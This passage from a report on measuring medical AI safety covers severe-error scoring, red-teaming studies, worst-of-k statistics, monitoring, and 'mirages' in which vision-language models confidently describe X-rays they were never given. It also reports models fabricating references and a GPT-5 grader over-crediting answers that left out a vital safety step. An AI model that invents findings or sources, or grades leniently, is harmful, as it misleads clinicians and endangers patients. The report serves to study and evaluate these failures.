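2. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 options.
3. Three physicians rated every option. They judged how much harm a doctor could cause by taking an inappropriate action or omitting an appropriate one.
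4. Each model wrote a free-text plan, and another language model checked which of the rated options it contained.
5. The researchers counted the cases with at least one severe error and calculated a score that gives severe errors more weight.

That score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. Recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the plan includes, and precision falls when the plan includes inappropriate ones. In the latest version, mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. For example, a patient might need one action whose omission would be a severe error and three whose omission would be mild errors. A plan with only the three less important actions includes 75% of the appropriate actions, but its weighted recall is 3/27, or 11%. A plan with only the most important action has a weighted recall of 24/27,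 or 89%.

Wu and colleagues chose these weights partly because adjusting them slightly barely changed the ranking of models. That makes the ranking more robust, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The 28 models made potentially severe errors in up to 22.6% of cases, and the best models made about a third as many such errors as the worst. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. A plan that merely reassured every patient did more harm than any of the models. The researchers warn that these rates describe their selected cases and can't serve as rates of injury in practice. In a comparison with 101 generalist physicians, those working without AI scored well below the leading models.

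Since omissions cause so much of the harm, a system that says less isn't necessarily safer. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, Wu and colleagues found that safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint, meaning a tendency to avoid recommendations of uncertain value. They told some models to limit themselves to a few actions and avoid harm "at all costs", and at other times to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Under the second, looser instruction, GPT-5, which was already restrained, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended more freely, became less safe. Both models date from 2025, but the result suggests that scoring rules that penalise only what a system says could reduce confident errors and still leave patients worse off.

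#### How closely harm follows benchmark scores

Wu and colleagues compared their results with scores on general tests of reasoning and medical knowledge. They report R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another explains. The table gives the median R² across the benchmarks.

| Models compared | R² with F1 | R² with severe-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.62 | 0.53 |
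| Top half | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Across the full range of models, those with higher benchmark scores clearly tended to make fewer severe errors. Among the strongest models, a benchmark score explained only about 9% of the variation in severe errors, so it would be a poor way for a hospital to choose between them. According to the December 2025 version, common signs of a model's intelligence did not reliably predict its safety. The newer results support that claim only for the strongest models.

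Part of the fall in R² is a statistical effect of comparing models that resemble one another. Height is a much better guide to weight among all adults than among people who are all about six feet tall. If benchmark scores followed a bell curve and their relationship with harm stayed the same, restricting the comparison to the top half would by itself cut the two R² values to about 0.37 and 0.29. The reported values are lower than that, but they are based on a couple of dozen models at most, so chance could explain the rest of the fall. Whatever the cause, benchmark scores are a weaker guide to harm among strong models, which are the ones hospitals choose from. But the figures don't establish that strong models become dangerous in a new way that accuracy fails to capture.

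In a later revision of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues report that four clinical tools that use retrieval outperformed general models and handled altered cases better. Retrieval had only a modest effect in RadSaFE-200, but the two results may not conflict, because the clinical tools search different sources and do much more than add passages to a question. The general models also needed a carefully worded request to perform their best, while the clinical tools did not, so some of the clinical tools' advantage may come from how the systems were set up.

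### Average scores and worst answers

Another approach is to look directly at a system's worst answers. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios on subjects from chest pain and suicidal thoughts to privacy and billing. Many included complications such as missing context, conflicting details or a change in the patient's ethnicity or sex. The researchers gave 690 randomly chosen scenarios to eleven systems and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Six of the eleven systems illustrate the range of results.

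| System | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest average score of the eleven systems, yet it failed at least one scenario completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had the second-lowest average but never scored below 0.53. Across the systems, the rank correlation between average and lowest score is only about 0.4. Feier and colleagues conclude that variation and worst-case failures are better indicators of clinical safety than averages.

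Feier and colleagues' scoring is too weak to support such a strong conclusion. GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own, which ranked second. The researchers write that people confirmed all final scores, but they also report that reviewers checked only 760 answers, about 10% of the total. The reviewers found that GPT-5 gave too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a vital safety step. They checked all the high-risk scenarios, so they should have caught many of these grading mistakes, but similar ones may remain in the other 90%.

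Language models are unreliable judges of harm when they have to give it a numerical score. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which their scores agreed little more than chance would predict, at 0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They seem to do better on the narrower task of checking a plan against a list of specific actions. Wu and colleagues found that on this task, in NOHARM, language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

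The lowest score is also unreliable because it depends on one answer out of 690. That answer could reflect a dangerous recommendation, a technical fault or a grading mistake, and Feier and colleagues don't describe the scenarios that scored zero. A longer test will tend to produce a lower minimum even if the system is unchanged. The average is a flawed measure of dangerous errors because it includes administrative work. Scores for liability and for coding and billing averaged between 0.79 and 0.83, compared with about 0.96 for safety and for medical errors, so a system could lose marks mainly on paperwork.

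All of the study's researchers work at John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and they don't say who developed X-BAI, the top-scoring system. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The study still shows that a system can average above 0.97 and give an answer that the graders consider worthless.

#### Asking the same question many times

A language model may answer the same question well one time and badly the next, because it usually picks its words partly at random. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, measures this with a worst-of-*k* score. Physicians wrote marking criteria for a large set of conversations about health. The model responds to each conversation several times, and the score takes the lowest mark among *k* responses to each conversation, then averages those marks over all the conversations.

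If testers collect *n* answers to one conversation and sort their marks from lowest to highest, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the expected lowest mark among *k* randomly chosen answers is

worst-of-*k* = Σ *s*ᵢ × C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An answer is the lowest of the *k* only if the other *k* − 1 all come from those ranked above it, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose those *k* − 1.

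Suppose a model scores 0.9 on 95% of its attempts at each conversation and 0.1 on the other 5%. Its average score is 0.86. In sixteen attempts, it has a 56% chance of giving at least one bad answer, so its worst-of-16 score, the average lowest score in sixteen attempts, is about 0.45. A second model that always scores 0.86 would have the same average but a worst-of-16 score of 0.86. The first model would be riskier in a clinic where thousands of people ask similar questions.

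But worst-of-*k* can't detect an error that a model makes every time. A third model might score 0.1 on every attempt at one conversation in twenty and 0.9 on the rest. Its average and worst-of-16 scores would both be 0.86, even though one patient in twenty would always get bad advice. Such consistent errors seem common. In the closed-book part of RadSaFE-200, models repeated about two thirds of their high-risk errors with little variation when asked again. Worst-of-*k* is therefore best at exposing erratic systems, and hospitals need the severity labels of a test like NOHARM to find the consistently dangerous ones.

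### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare failure

A system that makes no dangerous errors in a test may still make them in practice. If it makes a dangerous error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a test with no dangerous errors, 3/*n* is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors, which statisticians call the rule of three.

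| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 (the size of RadSaFE-200) | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |
| 690 (the size of the red-teaming test) | 0.43%, or 1 in 230 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A perfect score on RadSaFE-200 would thus be compatible with a dangerous error rate as high as one in 67 cases. The same rule gave the earlier limit of one serious event in about 1,600 patients for Penda's trial in Nairobi. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

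The cases must be independent, but test designers often reuse cases to increase the count. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks but only 100 patients, each in eleven versions. Wu and colleagues found that results for versions of the same case were strongly correlated, at between 0.5 and 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. A system that made no severe errors on them could therefore have a true rate as high as about 2%, rather than the 0.27% calculated from 1,100 independent cases. Running 34 models on the same 200 questions doesn't add cases either, since each model is still tested on only 200.

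Comparing two models takes more cases than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model makes half as many severe errors as another, researchers would need about 430 independent cases per model if the worse model's severe-error rate is 10%, 4,700 if it is 1% and 47,000 if it is 0.1%. Current tests can therefore distinguish between models that often make severe errors, but not between models that rarely make them.

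Rare diseases make the problem worse. Among 300,000 ordinary patients, about 30 would have a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A system that recognised all 30 could still miss up to about 10% of other patients with that disease.

### Test sets with extra hard cases

Testers can find failures quickly by enriching the test set, which means including many more dangerous or unusual cases than a clinic would see. If a system mishandles 10% of atypical heart attacks, testing it on 50 such cases will reveal about five failures, whereas testing it on 50 ordinary patients with chest pain might reveal none.

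The raw failure rate in an enriched test isn't the rate that patients would face. Suppose a test has 500 ordinary cases and 500 hard ones, and a system fails on 5 of the ordinary cases and 50 of the hard ones. It has failed on 5.5% of the test. If hard cases make up only 1% of a clinic's patients, the expected failure rate there is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%

This correction, called reweighting, multiplies each group's failure rate by that group's share of the clinic's patients. It works only if someone knows the shares and the hard cases in the test resemble those in the clinic. Device testing often meets both conditions, because researchers can estimate how common a disease is and take extra patients from ordinary hospital records.

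Red-teaming scenarios meet neither condition. Nobody knows how often a real patient would present the mix of missing details and misleading context that a clinician invented to make a model fail. The failures that Feier and colleagues found show what can go wrong, but no reweighting can show how often it would happen in practice. NOHARM is closer to practice because it starts from real questions, but it includes ten cases from every specialty, selected for clinical significance, so common and uncommon problems don't appear in their natural proportions.

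Reweighting also can't recover the precision lost by testing fewer ordinary cases. In the example, the result depends mostly on the 500 ordinary cases, which have a weight of 0.99. Five failures among 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Compared with a test on 1,000 ordinary patients, the enriched test gives a much better estimate for hard cases and a worse one for the clinic as a whole. This suits people who would judge a system by its performance on rare and dangerous cases, but anyone who would judge it by overall benefit also needs a sample of ordinary patients.

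### What monitoring adds

A hospital that uses a system can observe far more patients than any test contains, in their natural proportions. Penda's clinics see about 400,000 visits a year, so a failure that affects one visit in 10,000 would occur there about 40 times a year. Monitoring can also catch problems that arise only in use, such as those caused by a new scanner, a new disease or a change in how doctors write their notes.

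A clinic may never learn that a system wrongly cleared a patient, because the patient may recover, go to another hospital or die at home. Random checks do little to find rare errors. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 visits, a random audit of 1,000 visits has less than a 10% chance of including one.

Hospitals can do better by checking suspicious cases at a higher rate, provided they record how they chose which cases to check. Suppose reviewers examine all 2,000 visits after which the patient soon came back or died, and a random 1% of the other 398,000. They find 20 serious errors in the first group and 2 in the second. Each of those 2 represents about 100 errors, so the estimated total is 20 + 200 = 220, or about one in every 1,800 visits. Without the random sample, the hospital would have counted only 20. But the estimate is very uncertain because most of it depends on two errors, and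 the true total could be anywhere from about 45 to 740.

Visits handled with an old version of the model are only partial evidence about a new one. If a developer replaces the model every three months, Penda would have about 100,000 visits with each version. If none of those visits involved a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about one in 33,000, assuming the clinics would have noticed every error. Wind and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure dangerous errors again on their own cases before recording an upgrade as a safety improvement. This is sensible, since an upgrade can raise accuracy and still introduce a new fault.

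Monitoring can show how often patients come to harm with a system in place, but not how often they would have come to harm without it. To estimate that, a hospital needs a comparison group, which it could create by introducing the system at randomly chosen clinics first.

### What would settle the question

The disagreement is about whether equally accurate systems differ in their severe errors. Researchers could test this by running twenty or more current systems, including the leading closed models, on several thousand independent cases that ask for a full plan and not just a diagnosis. Some cases would be a random sample of ordinary patients, and the rest would involve rare or dangerous conditions whose frequency is known. Several clinicians would rate the severity of each possible error without knowing which system made it.

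The cases would have to stay secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the NOHARM cases and then built two systems with access to them. Both systems performed almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

The researchers would then randomly split the cases in half. They would use the first half to identify systems that made a higher number of severe errors than expected from their accuracy, and the second to check whether the same systems did so again. If the excess disappeared, it was probably due to chance, and average accuracy would be an adequate guide for errors common enough to measure. If some systems repeatedly made twice as many severe errors as others with the same accuracy, hospitals would need to measure harm separately before choosing one.

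Researchers should also compare successive versions of the same product, since hospitals decide on upgrades more often than on new suppliers. If severe errors consistently fell as accuracy rose, that would support the argument that general progress protects patients with unusual conditions. Even a few upgrades that raised accuracy but clearly increased severe errors would justify checking every new version. A study of several thousand cases could show how upgrades affect severe errors that occur in about 1% of cases or more. For errors that affect one patient in 10,000, only monitoring across many hospitals would provide enough cases.

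## What systems do when the evidence is sparse

A system can lack evidence for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If a doctor describes a patient in two lines, the system should ask for more detail or offer several possible causes. If a scan fails to upload, the system should report that the scan is missing. If researchers haven't settled a question, the system should explain how weak the research is. Language models have often given confident answers in all of these situations, although some widely quoted figures exaggerate the problem.

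### Patients with few details

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 medical cases from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference. As each case unfolded, the models had to give a differential diagnosis (a list of the diseases that could explain the patient's condition), then suitable tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan, and answer other questions along the way. Each model went through every case three times, which produced 16,254 responses in total, or 258 per model in each run. The models range from 2024 releases such as Claude 3 Opus to 2025 releases such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

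Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says in its press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that the models underperform on differential diagnosis when information is lacking. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that they failed to provide appropriate differential diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* repeats the figure.

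The number comes from the paper, where failure rates for differential diagnosis often exceeded 0.80, but Rao and colleagues counted any answer that was not completely correct as a failure. The questions asked the models to select every disease that applied, so choosing all the right diseases and one wrong one counted as a failure, the same as choosing only wrong ones.

Suppose a question lists ten diseases and a model has an 85% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it fails about 80% of the time. The table shows the failure rate for lists of different lengths.

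| Chance of judging each disease correctly | Failure rate with 5 diseases | Failure rate with 10 diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 56% | 80% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% |
| 98% | 10% | 18% |

Real judgements aren't independent, and a model whose mistakes cluster in a few hard questions will fail fewer questions than this. But a model can fail more than 80% of the questions and still be right about most of the diseases on the list.

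The models' overall accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.90. These figures almost certainly include partial credit, because on this measure the models scored only about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. The gap would have been much wider if an imperfect list of possible diagnoses had earned no credit.

#### A score for balanced performance

Rao and colleagues also introduce a score, PrIME-LLM, to reward models that do well at every stage. They mark a model's accuracy on each of the five kinds of question along five evenly spaced spokes, join the marks, and divide the area inside by the area for perfect accuracy. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the circle, the score is

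(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy, *a*, on every kind of question therefore scores *a*². Squaring spreads the models out, since accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become 0.66 and 0.81. The reported scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, and Rao and colleagues present the wider spread as evidence that plain accuracy obscures important differences. But the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.98, so they rank the models in almost the same order. Rearranging the spokes can also change the score, because the formula multiplies only neighbouring accuracies.

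The formula gives another reason to think that the accuracy figures include partial credit. A model with 20% accuracy on differential diagnosis and perfect accuracy on everything else would score 0.68, but eleven models that developers had optimised to work through problems in several steps averaged 0.76.

Those eleven reasoning models did better than the other ten, which averaged 0.67. But the researchers left web search and any optional reasoning settings off to compare the basic models, so some models would probably have done better as people normally use them. The models might have done worse on unpublished cases, because the MSD Manual is public and its cases may have been in the training data.

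#### What the staged cases show

The models in the study were weakest at differential diagnosis, when they had the least information, and newer models had not closed the gap. However, both the task and the amount of information change between stages. Choosing every plausible disease from a list may be harder than naming the most likely one, even for someone who has all the test results. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask the same question about the same patient with and without the test results.

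Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians preserve uncertainty while language models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate they report can't establish this, because a model fails whether it chooses too few diseases or too many. No clinicians answered the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't design the study to compare models with people.

The study also does not show whether a model would notice on its own that it needed more information. The models were generally better at choosing tests than at listing diseases, but they had already been told to choose tests.

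Another study did compare a model with physicians and had a much more favourable result. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises work in *Science* in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 consistently outperformed physicians on tasks that included 143 published case conferences and real emergency department cases. According to the summary, such models may be especially useful as a second opinion early in care, when information is limited.

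Part of the conflict comes from differences in scoring. The Substack writer allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the *Science* study's marking rewards long lists of diseases, which helps a language model most when there are few facts to narrow the list. A list of ten diseases that includes the right one could do well under such marking and fail under Rao and colleagues' rule. The writer adds that the model's advantage shrank as information accumulated, and that five of the study's six experiments used physicians' results from earlier publications. Neither way of marking measures whether the length of the list suits the evidence. A doctor who knows only two symptoms needs a long list, but also needs to know which of the diseases on it require a test that day.

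### How far new information shifts a judgement

Medical schools can test reasoning under uncertainty more directly with the script concordance test. A question might describe a woman with sudden chest pain, ask the candidate to consider a blood clot in the lung, and then add that she took a long flight last week. The candidate rates how the flight changes the likelihood of a clot on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely".

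Such questions often have no single right answer, so examiners compare each reply with the replies of an expert panel. Under the usual rule, a reply's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular reply. If six of ten experts choose "somewhat more likely", three choose "much more likely" and one chooses "no more or less likely", the replies score 1, 0.5 and 0.17.

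McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 questions of this kind to ten language models and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (who have finished it). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

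The pattern of mistakes matters more here than the scores. The models chose extreme answers too often and changed their estimates when the new information should have made no difference. This pattern is better evidence of premature certainty than the failure rate in the staged cases, because the questions measure how much new information changes a judgement, and doctors answered them too.

Part of the apparent overconfidence may still come from the scoring. If experts rarely agree on an extreme answer, a candidate can gain marks by avoiding the ends of the scale. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, rather than whether the patient had the disease.

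PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible with uncertain cases. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, offers some support, since the reasoning model o1-preview scored lower (58.5%) than GPT-4o (63.6%), which is not a reasoning model. But o3, also a reasoning model, later came first. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

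*ER-Reason* (2025) adapts the method to emergency care. Emergency physicians wrote the cases from real patients' notes, with three to five possible diagnoses for each. The questions in an ordinary script concordance test are independent, but here each question adds the evidence that became available at the next stage of the visit, so a model has to keep revising its assessment of the same patient. The Gateway reports that McCoy has put his benchmark online and is helping to build a wider one that measures models' tendencies, including how aggressively they order tests. That would come closer to measuring whether a system seeks missing information.

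### Missing images

Many vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, will describe an X-ray they haven't been given. When a file is missing, the correct response takes little judgement, because nobody can read an X-ray without seeing it.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes an image the user never supplied, without expressing doubt or acknowledging that the image is missing. It distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model makes a mistake about evidence it does have, such as when it reports a nonexistent nodule on a real scan.

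The researchers measured how often models describe images they haven't received. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without any images. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, the models gave confident descriptions of the missing images, called mirages, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction, common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

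GPT-5 graded the answers, checking only whether each one mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. Every other answer counted as a mirage, including those that gave general information without claiming to see a picture, so the rates may be somewhat too high. The published examples are clear mirages, though. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report describing clear lungs and a normal heart outline on a chest X-ray. Gemini-3-Pro described a large acute stroke on the left side of the brain. When the researchers asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle.

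#### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

These requests stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have encouraged the model to find something wrong. The result therefore applies best to software that indicates an image is attached but fails to send it, and it comes from only one model. An invented normal report could be more dangerous than an invented alarming diagnosis, because a doctor will usually look at the scan after an alarming diagnosis but may stop investigating after a normal report.

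How people reach a model also matters. Asadi and colleagues ran their main tests through APIs, which other software uses to send requests to a model. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps, but the rates became similar once the researchers added a line stating the number of attachments. A hospital that connects a model to its record system would normally use an API, so it can't rely on the safeguards that its doctors see in a chat app.

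Software can prevent the simplest version of this error by checking that a file exists before it calls the model. This check will not detect a blank image or another patient's scan.

#### High scores without images

Mirages are hard to detect from benchmark scores, because models can answer many image questions correctly without the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four models still kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable to this.

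The paper's own counts for three of the benchmarks give a lower range, from 47% to 75%. They also seem to contradict its claim that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from seeing them. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. Some of the accuracy without images comes from lucky guesses, since MicroVQA is multiple-choice and the radiology benchmark has yes-or-no questions.

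Even so, the text of a question can reveal a great deal. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out part of the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in the questions, which would be useless for a real patient. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not proof that a model can read an X-ray, though the result doesn't show that other models ignore images, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. Rao and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro was 9 points more accurate on questions with images than on those without, but the gap could reflect either skill with images or easier questions.

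Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The deletion removes easy questions and questions that models guessed correctly, but keeps those whose wording points toward a wrong answer. Scores on the remaining questions therefore understate how well a model interprets images, and the researchers warn against treating them as absolute measures. They also recommend a simpler approach, which is to run each test with and without images and report the difference.

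#### Why models describe missing images

One experiment by Asadi and colleagues bears on the theory that scoring rewards guessing. They told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. It was less accurate than when it received the same question with no warning, so a developer comparing scores would see a penalty for acknowledging that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues think the warning makes the model more conservative and that it otherwise draws on hidden patterns in the questions. The warning also asked the model to write out its reasons, which may have affected the result, and they tested only one model this way.

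*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes mirages to ordinary training, in which the loss never covers responses to absent or unrelated images, so nothing teaches the model to decline. The paper's remedy has two stages, the first of which trains a model to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. Across ten base models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

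After the training, blank images no longer produced any mirages. The remaining mirages came mainly from mismatched images of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray paired with a question about a different chest X-ray. In a hospital, such a mix-up could give one patient another's diagnosis. The training also made models decline some valid images, and tests that reward abstention have to count those refusals as errors. But the training removed most mirages, which is good evidence that they are avoidable in these models.

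A model may also receive the right image but answer from the text of the question. A single answer doesn't show whether this happened, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image and labels those that seem not to depend on it. It then tests whether the same distinction can be detected in the numbers the model computes internally. The label is approximate, because a model could use the image and still reach the answer that the text alone suggested.

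### Questions that research has not settled

Some questions are hard to answer even with a patient's complete record and scans. For example, doctors may have only small or conflicting studies on whether a supplement helps athletes recover. A good answer would make this clear and might still include a recommendation.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a *BMJ Open* study in which researchers put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all topics prone to misinformation. Experts rated an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. They also looked for false balance, in which an answer gives scientific and unscientific claims equal standing.

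Half of the 250 answers were problematic, and 19.6% were highly problematic. Grok did worst, with 58% of its answers rated problematic, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI, according to The Straits Times. Overall quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots. BMJ Group describes 29 of Grok's 50 answers, also 58%, as highly problematic, but that number appears to cover all its problematic answers.

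The type of question made a larger difference. Among answers to open-ended questions, such as which supplements are best for health, 32% were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, which often had one correct answer. Most exam benchmarks use closed questions, so they would miss much of this problem.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation. One asked which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer, which assumes that some can. The error rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for neutral questions. The Straits Times reports that the team tested free versions and that paid or newer ones may do better. By late 2026, the tested versions were more than a year and a half old.

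#### Refusals and doubt

Only two of the 250 answers were refusals, both from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The low refusal rate alone is weak evidence of how the chatbots handle uncertainty, because scientists agree on the answers to many of the questions, and refusing to say whether vaccines cause autism would be a failure. More relevantly, the chatbots answered with consistent confidence and few caveats, including on topics where they often went wrong, though this does not amount to a test of calibration.

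#### Weak research or bad information

The chatbots did better on some topics than others. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives z-scores, which measure how far each result lies from what would be expected if topic made no difference, with negative values meaning fewer problems. Vaccines scored −2.57, cancer −2.12, stem cells +1.25, athletic performance +3.74 and nutrition +4.35. Values between about −2 and +2 can easily arise by chance, so the stem cell result is not clearly worse than average, although it is worse than the vaccine result.

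This study doesn't show whether chatbots fail because the research is thin. Nutrition and athletic performance also attract a huge amount of bad advice online, and chatbots learn from much of it, so a wrong answer could come from repeating a popular myth rather than overstating a small trial.

Vaccines are a partial comparison because there is both strong research and abundant misinformation about them. The chatbots did relatively well on vaccines, though about a quarter of their answers on vaccines and cancer were still problematic. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on eleven familiar vaccine myths. All three consistently rejected the false claims, even when the user appeared convinced. Misinformation alone therefore doesn't make a model fail, but vaccine myths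 may be unusually easy because so many rebuttals have been published.

The most useful topics to add would be those with little research and little misinformation, such as the best dose of an old drug for an uncommon condition. If chatbots were overconfident there too, the more likely cause would be that they don't recognise weak evidence. If they were suitably cautious, popular misinformation would better explain their results on nutrition.

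#### Newer models and false references

Newer chatbots made fewer serious errors on a less contentious subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained inaccurate or misleading information, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors. None of the answers was potentially harmful, though by the rule of three this is compatible with a harmful rate of up to about 7%. The questions were not comparable with those in *BMJ Open*, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone.

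False references have proved more persistent, and they matter here because a list of studies makes weak evidence look strong. In the *BMJ Open* study, the chatbots' references had a median completeness of 40%, and in 25 attempts none produced a fully accurate list. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found the same problem in later models. ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. It would score lower for this on a test that rewarded complete answers, though a missing reference is less misleading than an invented one.

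#### Preserving the certainty of a source

Systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question, can be used to judge how well a model reports uncertainty, because many of them rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A chatbot that turns "low-certainty evidence suggests a small benefit" into "this treatment helps" has changed the finding, even if it cites the right review.

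Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested how well three language models preserved expressions of diagnostic uncertainty in tasks such as summarising and revising clinical documents. They collected 1,200 documents and labelled 9,184 of these expressions at five levels of uncertainty. The models often preserved fewer than half of the expressions and had trouble telling neighbouring levels apart.

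Some of these changes may be harmless, since neighbouring levels of doubt can be close in meaning. But a doctor who reads "pneumonia" where the original had "possible pneumonia" may start treatment and skip the test that would have settled the diagnosis. The model didn't lose the doubt through missing knowledge, because the document it was given stated the correct level. Better retrieval would not necessarily fix the problem, because a model can find the right source and still leave out its caveats.

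Researchers could test directly whether a model reports the strength of evidence accurately by using systematic reviews' own certainty ratings as the answer key. They would ask each question with and without the review, to distinguish a model that doesn't know how strong the evidence is from one that fails to convey the rating in its answer. They could also alter the ratings in some copies to detect models that had memorised the published reviews. The scoring would have to penalise excessive doubt as well as excessive confidence. Otherwise, a model that called all evidence weak would do well, and patients might refuse treatments that work.

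## What systems do with rare diseases and unusual inputs

A system can make errors on a patient's record that contains everything a doctor needs, because little in the system's training resembled that record. Four kinds of these atypical inputs cause errors in different ways.

| Kind of input | Example | Why a system may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease or atypical presentation | A heart attack that causes only nausea and tiredness | Training included few such patients, or the findings fit another illness better |
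| Familiar question with a small change | An exam question whose right answer is missing from the options | The model recognises the usual answer but can't rule out the others |
| Noise or false content | A note that mentions a blood test that doesn't exist | Irrelevant or false text changes the answer |
| Data outside the training range | A scan made with much less data than usual | Software fills the gaps with patterns from other patients |

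Specialised systems now identify many rare diseases, sometimes more often than doctors do. Models with excellent exam scores have made errors when ordinary cases were changed slightly, though most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Rare diseases

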